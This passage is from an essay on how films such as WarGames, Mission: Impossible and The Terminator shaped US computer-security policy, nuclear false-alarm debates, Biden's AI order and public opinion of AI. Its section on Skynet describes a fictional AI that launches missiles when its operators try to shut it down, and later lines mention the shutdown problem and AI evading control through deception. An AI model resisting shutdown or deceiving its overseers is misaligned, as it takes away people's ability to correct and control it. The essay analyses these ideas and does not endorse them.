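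Reagan ordered three levels of protection. Agencies had to secure any system that handled classified information and protect systems with other sensitive government information in proportion to the risk. The government would also encourage private companies to protect their own systems. A steering group of senior officials would oversee the work, and a larger committee would write the detailed rules. The secretary of defense and the director of the NSA would carry out much of the policy, including setting technical standards and examining government systems for weaknesses.

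Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving the NSA, an agency that spied on foreigners, so much power over Americans' computers, and Congress passed a law that took much of that power away. The directive's committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, did form, although MEL Magazine incorrectly says that privacy concerns prevented it. In 1987 the committee issued guidance on the security of office computers, signed by Lieutenant General William Odom. The directive lasted until July 1990, when the president signed a revised version, as the National Security Council (1992) confirmed in a letter.

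### Work that had already begun

A CIA note from 1983 is a better record of how the directive started than anyone's memory. An official attached it on 7 September to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official wrote that Ken deGraffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small working group to rewrite a 1977 presidential directive on protecting telecommunications. The group had first met on 29 August, when it received a draft the NSA had prepared, and again on 6 September. The official warned that adding computers significantly changed the scope of the old directive, and that the NSA's part in the new one was controversial.

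Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames* or Reagan's question. The group first met less than twelve weeks after the White House meeting, and its main change was to add the subject Latham had reported on. This fits Kaplan's account, but it fits a routine revision equally well. A policy written in 1977 for telephone and radio links was going out of date as computers joined the networks. The NSA, which wrote the first draft, also had its own reasons to want the wider responsibility.

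Others had been working on computer security before the film came out. The Congressional Research Service finished a 241-page study of it in February 1983, and the Defense Department had a centre that tested the security of computers. In October 1983, Ware told a House subcommittee that professionals had first raised the subject about fifteen years earlier. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer and one of the film's strongest advocates, says Ware had spent years warning the Defense Department about intruders and that it had ignored him.

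Bankston finds it funny that Ware's warning finally reached the department through Hollywood and the president. His account is probably half right. Latham's quick reply suggests that at least some of the department's officials did not need the warning. But Reagan did, and a president can expect the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to answer a question within a week, which a researcher at RAND cannot. The film most likely helped by raising the rank of the people dealing with the problem, and perhaps by bringing the new policy forward. The evidence does not show that the policy depended on the film.

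David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, calls this kind of influence the "WarGames Effect". Scientists advise on a frightening film partly because they hope it will win attention and money for their subject. He told MEL Magazine that advisers on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to stop people giggling at the danger. If a film works this way, it carries the experts' concern to people with power, and the resulting policy began with those experts rather than with the screenwriter.

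The many retellings of the WarGames story add little to the evidence. MEL Magazine, New America and The War Zone all take the exchange with Vessey from Kaplan, so they do not independently confirm his account. Weinberg, who is closer to an independent witness, remembers that Reagan later described the film to a group of congressmen, but he does not report what Vessey said.

### Congress and the teenage hackers

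Members of Congress used the film more openly. Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, chaired three days of House hearings on computer security in September and October 1983. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* quotes a Slate passage about a hearing that began with a clip from *WarGames*, which Glickman said he had heard was quite realistic. He chose the scene in which Lightman changes his grade on the school's computer rather than one about the end of the world.

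He could also ask about real teenage hackers. That summer the press had reported that young people from Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s, had broken into computers at institutions including the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. One of them testified on the first day. The film and the 414s probably made each other more alarming. But the 414s would have made news without the film, so it is hard to say how much of Congress's interest came from either.

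The subcommittee's eventual report looked well beyond the film. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984) found that journalists consistently concentrated on hackers and other outsiders, but that the greatest threat came from employees with permission to use the computers. It recommended better clearance and training for staff, more research, and a national commission. None of its findings or recommendations mentions *WarGames*. GAO's testimony the following year, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), judged NSDD-145 to be broadly in line with those recommendations. The White House may have started from the film, but it and the committee arrived at similar policies within five months of each other.

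The House report on the bill that became the first federal computer crime law in October 1984 mentions *WarGames* by name. An encyclopedia article, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, quotes the report, which called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could automatically dial other computers and gain access to them. The report is official evidence from the period that legislators had the film in mind, but it supports only the realism of Lightman's use of a modem. It does not discuss whether a computer might start a war.

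The 1984 law made it a crime to use a computer without authority to obtain national security secrets or private financial records, or to interfere with the government's computers. Congress broadened it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law against hacking. Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions* says that legislators screened *WarGames* while developing the 1986 act, and that the first major political debate about hacking focused on the film.

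The idea of a federal computer crime law predated the film. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on such a bill on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened, and published the hearing as *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984). Some enthusiasts still credit the film with the law. New America, for instance, writes that Vessey's answer to Reagan led to it. The film gave the law's supporters an example that was easy to picture, which may well have helped them get it passed.

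In his review of *WarGames*, quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, Roger Ebert wrote that computers follow their programs to illogical conclusions, and that sooner or later one of these "sublimely confident thinking machines" would blow everybody up. Congress responded to the film by outlawing the kind of hacking Lightman did, but it passed no law about computers like the WOPR.

### When a test looked like an attack

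NORAD had mistaken a simulation for an attack before *WarGames* came out. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who would later sign the committee's guidance on office computers. Odom told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States, then called again to say that the number was 2,200.

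The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents about the alarms, includes an account of that night by Robert Gates, a former official on Brzezinski's staff. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

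NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce the failure. Press reports incorrectly blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape.

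This closely resembles the scene in *WarGames* in which the WOPR puts an imaginary attack on the screens at NORAD. Lasker says that he and Parkes did most of their research in 1979, and he remembers Hartinger telling them about false alarms. But when he explains the story's origin, he mentions a documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking, not the events of that November. The real alarms probably influenced the film, but Lasker does not confirm it.

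The military also responded to the incident independently of the film. By June 1980 it was moving NORAD's testing to a separate computer so that a simulated attack could not reach the live system in the same way again.

This did not prevent the next alarms, which had another cause. NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages to other commands, reporting "000" incoming missiles. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, and the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD left its computers running to find the fault, and three days later it happened again. An official described the repeat that afternoon in a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Pentagon traced the trouble to a 46-cent chip and badly designed messages, though engineers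 could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reconstructs the June accidents from the surviving documents and notes that the official accounts do not entirely agree.

Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, told the president to expect more false alarms. He was confident that "human safeguards", meaning the people who checked the computers' warnings, would prevent any irreversible action. During each previous false alarm, they had checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert.

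Others were less calm. A scientist at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, told UPI (2019) that in November 1979 the military's worldwide command system "was going to war" and nearly took the country to war too. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote at the time that such alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

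Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the false alarms came from deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided learning this by blaming a cheap chip or a clumsy technician. The alarms had also come at fairly favourable moments. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the same faulty messages might have looked much more believable.

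The four known false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are too few to settle the argument between Brown and Sagan. Even if officers mishandled one false alarm in every twenty, which would be a terrible rate for a mistake of this kind, they would have had about an 80 per cent chance of handling all four correctly.

### Launch on warning

A false alarm is more dangerous when people have less time to recognise it. Under launch on warning, a president may fire nuclear missiles as soon as sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Satellites could give about half an hour's notice of missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Submarines could fire from much closer, and an older American radar system gave as little as three minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles. According to Gates, Brzezinski thought Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide.

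Supporters of launching on warning usually argue that the enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose the missiles. An enemy who expects him to wait also has more reason to attack. Opponents reply that American submarines could retaliate days later, so waiting would not leave the country defenceless. They add that a mistaken launch would start the war the missiles are meant to prevent.

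Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought the policy had undermined the safeguards Brown relied on. He argued that planners weakened the older requirement to confirm an attack was really in progress when they made launching under attack a standard option in the late 1970s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that errors of this sort are common enough that several may eventually coincide and convince the people in charge, in the few minutes they have, that an attack is real.

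This argument is about loss of control, though nobody making it expects a computer to seize the missiles. People still control the launch, but they know only what the machines show them and have almost no time to check it. Norbert Wiener warned of this danger in 1960, when he wrote about machines that work too fast for their operators to follow. The false attack on the screens in *WarGames* is more believable than the WOPR's attempt to launch missiles on its own. A false attack had already appeared on real screens, but the real equipment would have made the WOPR's launch attempt impossible.

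There is little sign that the film changed policy on this point. Weinberg says it strengthened Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but that Reagan had formed his views about them well before he saw it. Weinberg also says it is "just not true" that films shaped Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly modelled Lightman, claims that after Reagan saw *WarGames* both superpowers disconnected their systems and put more people in charge of them. He gives no evidence, and NSDD-145 ordered neither change. In 2012 campaigners were still asking the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert, partly because of the danger of a false alarm.

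On 10 October 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that he had watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys a town in Kansas, and that it had left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). This is better evidence of a film's effect on his feelings about nuclear war, because he recorded it himself before anyone had a reason to tell stories about it, but the film has no runaway computer.

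### Biden and the Entity

At Camp David forty years later, President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity has escaped its makers. In the opening minutes it tricks a Russian submarine into sinking itself, and governments spend the rest of the film competing to control the AI. The Associated Press reported that Biden had seen the film one weekend before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023.

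*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in it. This wording implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Fortune (2023) nevertheless reported that the Entity had helped inspire the order. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* went further in its headline, and its article wrongly called Reed the chief of staff. The claim had become much stronger within a few days, without any new evidence.

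Boak and O'Brien describe months of other influences. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned company executives, civil rights groups and scientists. In June, the month before the film reached cinemas, he told campaigners at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed. Aides also showed him fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and a program that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. Reed called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

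The order was correspondingly broad. Biden used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government. He told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards, and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Other parts covered privacy, discrimination, consumers and workers. The definition of the most powerful models does sound like the film, because it lists the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers, alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks. But researchers had been warning about such models for years, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the film influenced it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

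The evidence of a film's influence is stronger for Reagan than for Biden. After seeing WarGames, Reagan asked a question, Vessey and Latham answered it, and within three months officials were drafting a policy on the same subject, though they might have drafted it anyway. Reed's account of Biden came within months of the event, whereas much of the testimony about Reagan came decades later. But Reed says only that Biden worried more, and mentions no question Biden asked or instruction he gave because of the Entity.

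Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of fake images and sounds led Biden to make labelling a priority in the order, and that he wanted to protect older people from callers who imitated their relatives. On this evidence, the cloned voices and the false picture of his dog probably influenced the order more than the Entity did.

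## The Terminator and public opinion

*The Terminator* (1984) is usually said to have influenced the public, who supposedly fear AI because they grew up with its killer robot, whereas claims about *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible* mostly concern what a president did after seeing the film. Surveys and experiments, the best evidence about public opinion, show that *The Terminator* is very well known, but not that it has made people in general more afraid of AI.

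### Skynet in the two films

In James Cameron's film, a robot that looks like a man arrives in Los Angeles from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress, before she can give birth to the leader of a human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier who has followed it to protect her, explains how the war began. The military had connected Skynet, a new defence network, to everything and trusted it with control. Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off.

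In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), another robot gives Sarah a fuller account of Skynet's rise. The company behind Skynet first supplies computers that fly bombers without crews, with a perfect record. The government then removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet starts work on 4 August 1997, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet launches its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

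Skynet has a different motive in each of the first two films. In the first, it condemns humanity after hardly any thought. In the second, like HAL, it acts when people try to disconnect it, so the sequel is closer to the shutdown problem. The sequel also better explains why people trusted the machine, since a perfect record with bombers might persuade a government. But that record is weak evidence of how a machine will behave when somebody tries to turn it off.

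Both films describe Skynet in only a few lines of dialogue and never show it on screen. Audiences instead see the robot, which is the best-known picture of AI out of control even though nobody loses control of it in either film. In the first film, it does exactly what Skynet sent it to do. In the second, a robot that the resistance has captured and reprogrammed obeys a ten-year-old boy, even when he forbids it to kill anyone. At the end, it asks Sarah to destroy it because engineers could use the chip in its head to build Skynet and it cannot destroy itself.

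### A Terminator in every article

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first started talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She dislikes the picture because it suggests a scheming, malevolent machine, and she says real AI systems have no malevolence. Many researchers share her objection to films of this kind. "Every article" is probably an exaggeration, but she was there, and her complaint is partly against her own interest, since a frightening picture presumably brought the institute some readers.

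Journalists also mention the film in stories that would make sense without it. *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*, a report by the local television station KREM, covers a poll in which 57 per cent of 1,004 registered voters called AI a threat to the human race. The reporter remarks that AI can be scary to think about, especially for people who have seen *The Terminator* or *Eagle Eye*. The poll figure doesn't show what the voters had watched, but a reader could easily take the remark as an explanation of the result.

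The pictures may misrepresent what the articles said. Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They found that interest in AI grew after 2009 and that the coverage was generally more positive than negative, though worries about loss of control had increased in recent years, according to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). Javorsky could still be right, because she was talking about articles on AI risk, which were only a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. A study of the text would also not show whether a positive article was illustrated with a metal skull.

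The tone may have changed since. Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo that compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage of AI increased after the launch and became more negative, especially in regional papers. ChatGPT, which millions of people could try for themselves, is a more obvious cause of that change than The Terminator, which came out in 1984.

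### How many people know the Terminator

Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, part of a master's thesis, reports that 76 per cent of Germans aged 16 and over named the Terminator when an interviewer asked which machines with AI they knew from films, books or comics. The thesis cites a press release of 25 June 2019 from the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, which had hired the Allensbach polling institute. A second release, the society's *Umfrage* (2019), confirms that it commissioned a representative survey from Allensbach that year, but covers a different survey question.

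*Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the engineering company Yokogawa, gives the sample size as 1,283 and adds that 65 per cent named R2-D2, the small robot in *Star Wars*, and 59 per cent named K.I.T.T., the talking car in *Knight Rider*, both of them friendly characters. Such high figures for three different characters suggest that people chose from a list rather than answering from memory. The company writes that these characters represent AI in the minds of the people questioned, which goes too far, because somebody who thinks the Terminator is ridiculous would still recognise him.

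The society's second release gives a reason to doubt that the Terminator dominates people's idea of AI. Only 19.3 per cent of Germans thought of AI machines as rather male, 3.5 per cent thought of them as rather female, and most did not assign them a sex. If three-quarters of the country pictured Arnold Schwarzenegger whenever they heard about AI, the share who thought of the machines as male should have been much higher.

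Many people who recognise the Terminator also don't expect machines to take over. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported in October 2020 that 20 per cent of 1,004 people expected machines to take over the world. A quarter expected AI not to work and to disappoint the high hopes for it. Even if everyone who expected a takeover also knew the Terminator, about three-quarters of the people who knew him did not expect one. The two surveys were a year apart and had different questions and respondents, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain.

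In 2016, CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* asked 1,021 American adults by telephone to choose the best film about AI. *I, Robot* came first with 27 per cent and *The Terminator* second with 18, while one person in five had seen none of the films on the list. The margin of error was four percentage points. The poll's findings have become less clear as others have cited them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 per cent of people had not seen any of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

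The question asked for people's favourites, so it doesn't show how many Americans had seen *The Terminator*. Someone who had seen it but preferred *Blade Runner* counted only for *Blade Runner*. Much of the poll was also a joke. Interviewers asked where people would hide from a robot army, and 14 per cent said they would stay put and welcome their new robot overlords.

The CBS News poll also asked about shutdown. Sixty-eight per cent of Americans thought it a good idea for every device with AI to have an off button, 13 per cent thought it unnecessary, and 15 per cent thought it pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on. That last answer comes close to the shutdown problem, and people chose it years before chatbots made AI an everyday subject. CBS News did not publish a breakdown showing whether those people had watched more films about robots than the rest.

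### What people say when asked about AI

Asking people about AI without mentioning films is a better way to find out whether a film shapes their idea of AI. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal did this in *Scary Robots* (2019), using an online survey of 1,078 people in Britain, weighted to represent the population. They asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 people answered. Forty-two per cent gave a plausible definition, such as a computer that learns or makes decisions, and a quarter mentioned robots.

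Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, perhaps because of its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small to support conclusions about the influence of fiction. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people think of AI mainly through Skynet. But people may not know where their ideas come from. Someone who wrote "scary robots" might have got the phrase from *The Terminator* without realizing it, and Cave and colleagues suggest that films are part of the reason people confuse AI with robots.

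They then showed everyone eight short statements about what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked whether they had heard each idea before, how they felt about it and whether they expected it to come true. People rated their feelings and expectations from 1 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

| Statement (shortened) | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
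|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| AI strengthens our military power | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them at work and socially | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| People come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |

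The fourth statement, which the authors call "Uprising", is the closest to *The Terminator*, but it doesn't mention an uprising. People read only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, a claim that an admirer of Good's ultraintelligent machine could also accept. The 45 per cent who were concerned may have been thinking of missiles, unemployment or nothing in particular. More people worried about depending on machines, and about preferring their company, than about computers becoming more powerful. These results would be surprising if Skynet were the main source of the public's fears.

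Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, and 40 per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, slightly behind social media and television reports. Only 13 per cent had learned about it from using products that contained it. One American treated fiction as evidence, writing that anybody who watched films or read science fiction would know that it "ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian was torn between seeing AI as something amazing and as "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

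The researchers sorted people's feelings about AI into groups. They gave "Skynet or Terminator" its own code and put it in a group called Futuristic, with robots and aliens, rather than in the group for worries. A frightened answer that mentioned the film could count in both. Critics of the film tend to forget that people may mention Skynet because it's the first futuristic thing that comes to mind, and this grouping allows for that possibility.

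### Watching and fearing

Several researchers have compared how much science fiction people watch with what they think of AI. In a nationally representative survey of 1,541 Americans, about 26 per cent reported a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, and exposure to science fiction predicted that fear. This result is consistent with the films frightening people.

The University of Delaware's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) reports the opposite. In March 2020, its researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,900 American adults. Among people who often watched science fiction, 67 per cent supported doing more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch it. The frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because the films so often portray AI negatively.

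Both results may be correct. One survey measured fear and the other measured support, and a person can fear a technology and still want more of it, as many people who work on AI seem to. But anyone who cites the result on fear as proof that films turn people against AI also has to explain the result on support.

Neither survey can show that watching science fiction caused people's opinions about machines. People who watch a lot of it choose to, and they may already have strong feelings about machines. Someone who finds robots frightening may enjoy horror films about them. Someone who loves gadgets may watch a lot of science fiction, which would make it look as if the genre makes people fond of technology. Age, education or other factors can also affect both viewing and opinion, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

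Age differences in attitudes to AI are not enough to show that *The Terminator* influenced public opinion. In June 2026, Bitkom (2026) reported that 69 per cent of 1,003 people in Germany saw AI as more of an opportunity and 27 per cent as more of a danger. Among people under 30, 81 per cent saw an opportunity, compared with 58 per cent of people aged 65 and over. The youngest of the older group were about 23 when the film came out, and everyone in the younger group was born after the sequel. But older people may also be warier of AI because they use it less, or because they are warier of new technology in general, and the age figures do not distinguish people who have seen the film from people who haven't.

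News may matter as much as films to public opinion about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans how they thought about AI. Some described it in terms of social progress and others as a Pandora's box. People who followed technology news were more likely to use each description.

An experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to watch, because the researchers decide who sees which film. Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot film afterwards had a clearer understanding of what humanoid robots were. They argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. The finding comes from the best-designed test of watching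 a film, and it isn't what the critics of *The Terminator* would have predicted. It may have depended on the film, though, since a gentle robot could have a very different effect from a murderous one.

Nobody could now run the ideal experiment on *The Terminator* in Germany or the United States, because it would need a group of people who had never come across the robot. Such people would be hard to find and unusual in other ways. Showing the film to people who already know it would measure only the effect of seeing it again.

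Scientific American reports another experiment, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, on people's expectations of chatbots. Users who expected a manipulative machine treated it with hostility, and its replies became hostile in turn, which seemed to prove them right. The magazine blames entertainment for such expectations. It may be right, but the experiment as described covers only the effects of those expectations, not their source. The Future of Life Institute has acted on a similar belief by sponsoring competitions for hopeful stories about AI. Such stories may not have much effect on the public if frightening films have little.

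### The campaign against killer robots

The debate over autonomous weapons has given researchers their best chance to test the film's influence, because both sides have made claims about it. In the 2010s a group of organisations began the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Its opponents accused it of using science fiction to frighten people. Newspapers often illustrated articles on the subject with pictures of Terminators.

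Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied the campaign by interviewing leading campaigners and attending its main events. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, she complained that scholars often asserted a connection between popular culture and world politics but rarely looked for it in observed behaviour. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from the same project, she wrote that most of the talk of science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers rather than from the campaign organisations. She also noticed that people in the debate used science fiction to make jokes, which defused arguments that might otherwise have turned hostile.

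The campaign's choice of the name "killer robots" could itself have frightened people, so Carpenter tested the name's effect with survey questions. Support stayed about the same whether she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the name helped the campaign get into the news, but that people were afraid because the weapons themselves are frightening.

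Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a larger experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and described for the politics website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, some of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their opinions, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

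Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only people who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and they were even more opposed if the questions about films came first.

With about 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of up to six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on the whole public. The effect on fans is also less certain than it looks. If one person in ten was a devoted fan, each half would have included about 50 of them, and a difference between groups that small would have to be around 20 points before anyone could be confident of it. The researchers varied the order of the questions and the name of the weapons, but not who was a fan, so the experiment cannot show whether films had turned fans against the weapons.

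Few respondents mentioned science fiction when the researchers asked them to explain their fears in their own words. They gave ethical and tactical reasons instead. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition to autonomous weapons was highest among the well educated, the well informed and the military. The people who know most about the subject are unlikely to be the ones most easily misled by a film. Soldiers have presumably seen *The Terminator* too, but they also know what it is like to work with weapons that malfunction.

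### Generals and Terminators

Military officials have used the film's language as freely as journalists have. Reynolds (2023) collected examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", asking what would happen when a machine that could kill had AI, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how America should respond if its competitors built Terminators that made faster decisions, even bad ones.

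Work's question almost reverses the film's story. Skynet is an American system, and its makers err by handing decisions over to it. In Work's version, the danger is that someone else will do so first, which is a reason to hurry. Selva kept closer to the film by asking whether commanders would understand their own machine, though he also wondered what adversaries would do. Two officials in the same department could therefore take the same robot as a warning against autonomous weapons and as a reason to compete over them, which suggests that the film did not determine either official's views.

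Reynolds argues that this kind of talk is harmful because it draws attention away from duller uses of AI. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, processes data that helps people decide whom to attack, and the company Palantir said in 2023 that its software was helping to choose targets in Ukraine. Neither system looks like a Terminator. An official can keep a promise never to build one, or a promise about nuclear launch, and still let software do most of the work of choosing a target.

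Reynolds's examples document officials using the *Terminator* phrases, but they don't show that the phrases changed a budget or a weapon, or that officials would have paid more attention to data processing without them. General John Shanahan had the opposite worry, that science fiction made AI easy to dismiss. He complained in testimony to Congress that AI remained science fiction to anyone who hadn't had a chance to use it, and he wanted people to believe that it was real. Reynolds also acknowledges that fictional scenarios can help military analysts break out of familiar ways of thinking.

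### Audiences outside the West

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Germany. Kelley and colleagues surveyed a wider range of countries and found large differences between them. They asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". Between 30 and 33 per cent expressed worry in Australia, Canada, the United States and France, compared with 21 per cent in Brazil, 14 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in Nigeria and 9 per cent in India.

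*The Terminator* is well known outside the West, so if seeing it were enough to make people worry, the differences between countries should be smaller. But the researchers did not report which films people had seen in each country, and some of the comparisons are shaky. They recruited from online panels, which overrepresent people from cities in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and Indian panelists have a reputation for giving the answers they think researchers want. South Korea is a more useful case because nearly everyone there is online. South Koreans described AI as useful more often than people in the other countries did, often mentioning assistants and appliances in their homes. People who are used to real machines may think less about fictional ones, though South Koreans may also have grown up with different stories.

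Brauner and colleagues describe a study by Cui and Wu (2019), which found that Chinese respondents were positive about AI overall and that those who used more media saw more benefits in it. Government control of the media may explain this. Brauner and colleagues also describe a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese papers more often presented it as unthreatening. These differences are a reason not to assume that films make everyone fear runaway machines, or that American surveys describe the public in general.

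### Should lawmakers allow for science fiction?

Some legal scholars argue that lawmakers should allow for the influence of science fiction before deciding whether to restrict AI. For decades, films and television series have shown machines that rebel, malfunction or try to exterminate humanity, and social science suggests that such stories encourage people to see AI negatively. On this view, proposals to pause AI development, ban it temporarily or license it through a new federal agency may owe something to a distorted view of the danger. These scholars also warn that a temporary ban might be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licensing might hold back innovation.

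The drawbacks of a ban, such as the difficulty of lifting it, are worth considering, but they don't depend on whether its supporters got the idea from Cameron or from a technical report. The rest of the argument depends on films having distorted public opinion, and the evidence for that is mixed. To correct for a distortion, a lawmaker needs to know its size and direction. If the Delaware survey is right that science fiction viewers are keener on AI than other people, and if their viewing is the reason, the correction would be to regulate more strictly.

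The argument also depends on the films having influenced the people who propose the rules, mostly researchers, campaigners and officials. A survey of the public is only indirect evidence about them. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, was unconvinced even in the case of killer robots, where the influence ought to be easiest to find. She pointed out that film and television have shown lethal robots in many ways, and asked why the uprising had become the politically important one. She suspected that people picked it out because they were already worried about the ethics of autonomous killing. On that view, people in the debate use the Terminator to express a concern they already have, much as Wiener used the story of the broom.

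A more careful complaint is that the films misdirect people's fears, even if they don't increase them. *Terminator wird uns nicht retten* ("Terminator won't save us"), published in 2018 by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, argues that science fiction distracts from AI's present legal and ethical problems. The Royal Society began a project on stories about AI because it saw a gap between the common stories and the state of the science. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, agrees that much popular coverage is sensational but defends evocative stories as a way into a technical subject that most people would otherwise never discuss.

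In the eight-country survey, many people expected ordinary problems that are not in *The Terminator*: 53 per cent expected AI to destroy more jobs, 52 per cent expected less privacy, and 46 per cent expected weaker personal relationships. These answers suggest that the films have not distracted people from such problems on a large scale.

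## Transcendence and researchers' quarrel with film plots

Researchers who worry about superintelligent machines have mostly treated films as a nuisance, but in 2014 four scientists used one to draw attention to their concerns. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell timed an article to the release of *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a man whose mind survives in a computer. They asked readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Other researchers preferred to leave films out of the discussion, and some worked out mathematically why a machine might resist shutdown even without malice.

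### An article timed to a film

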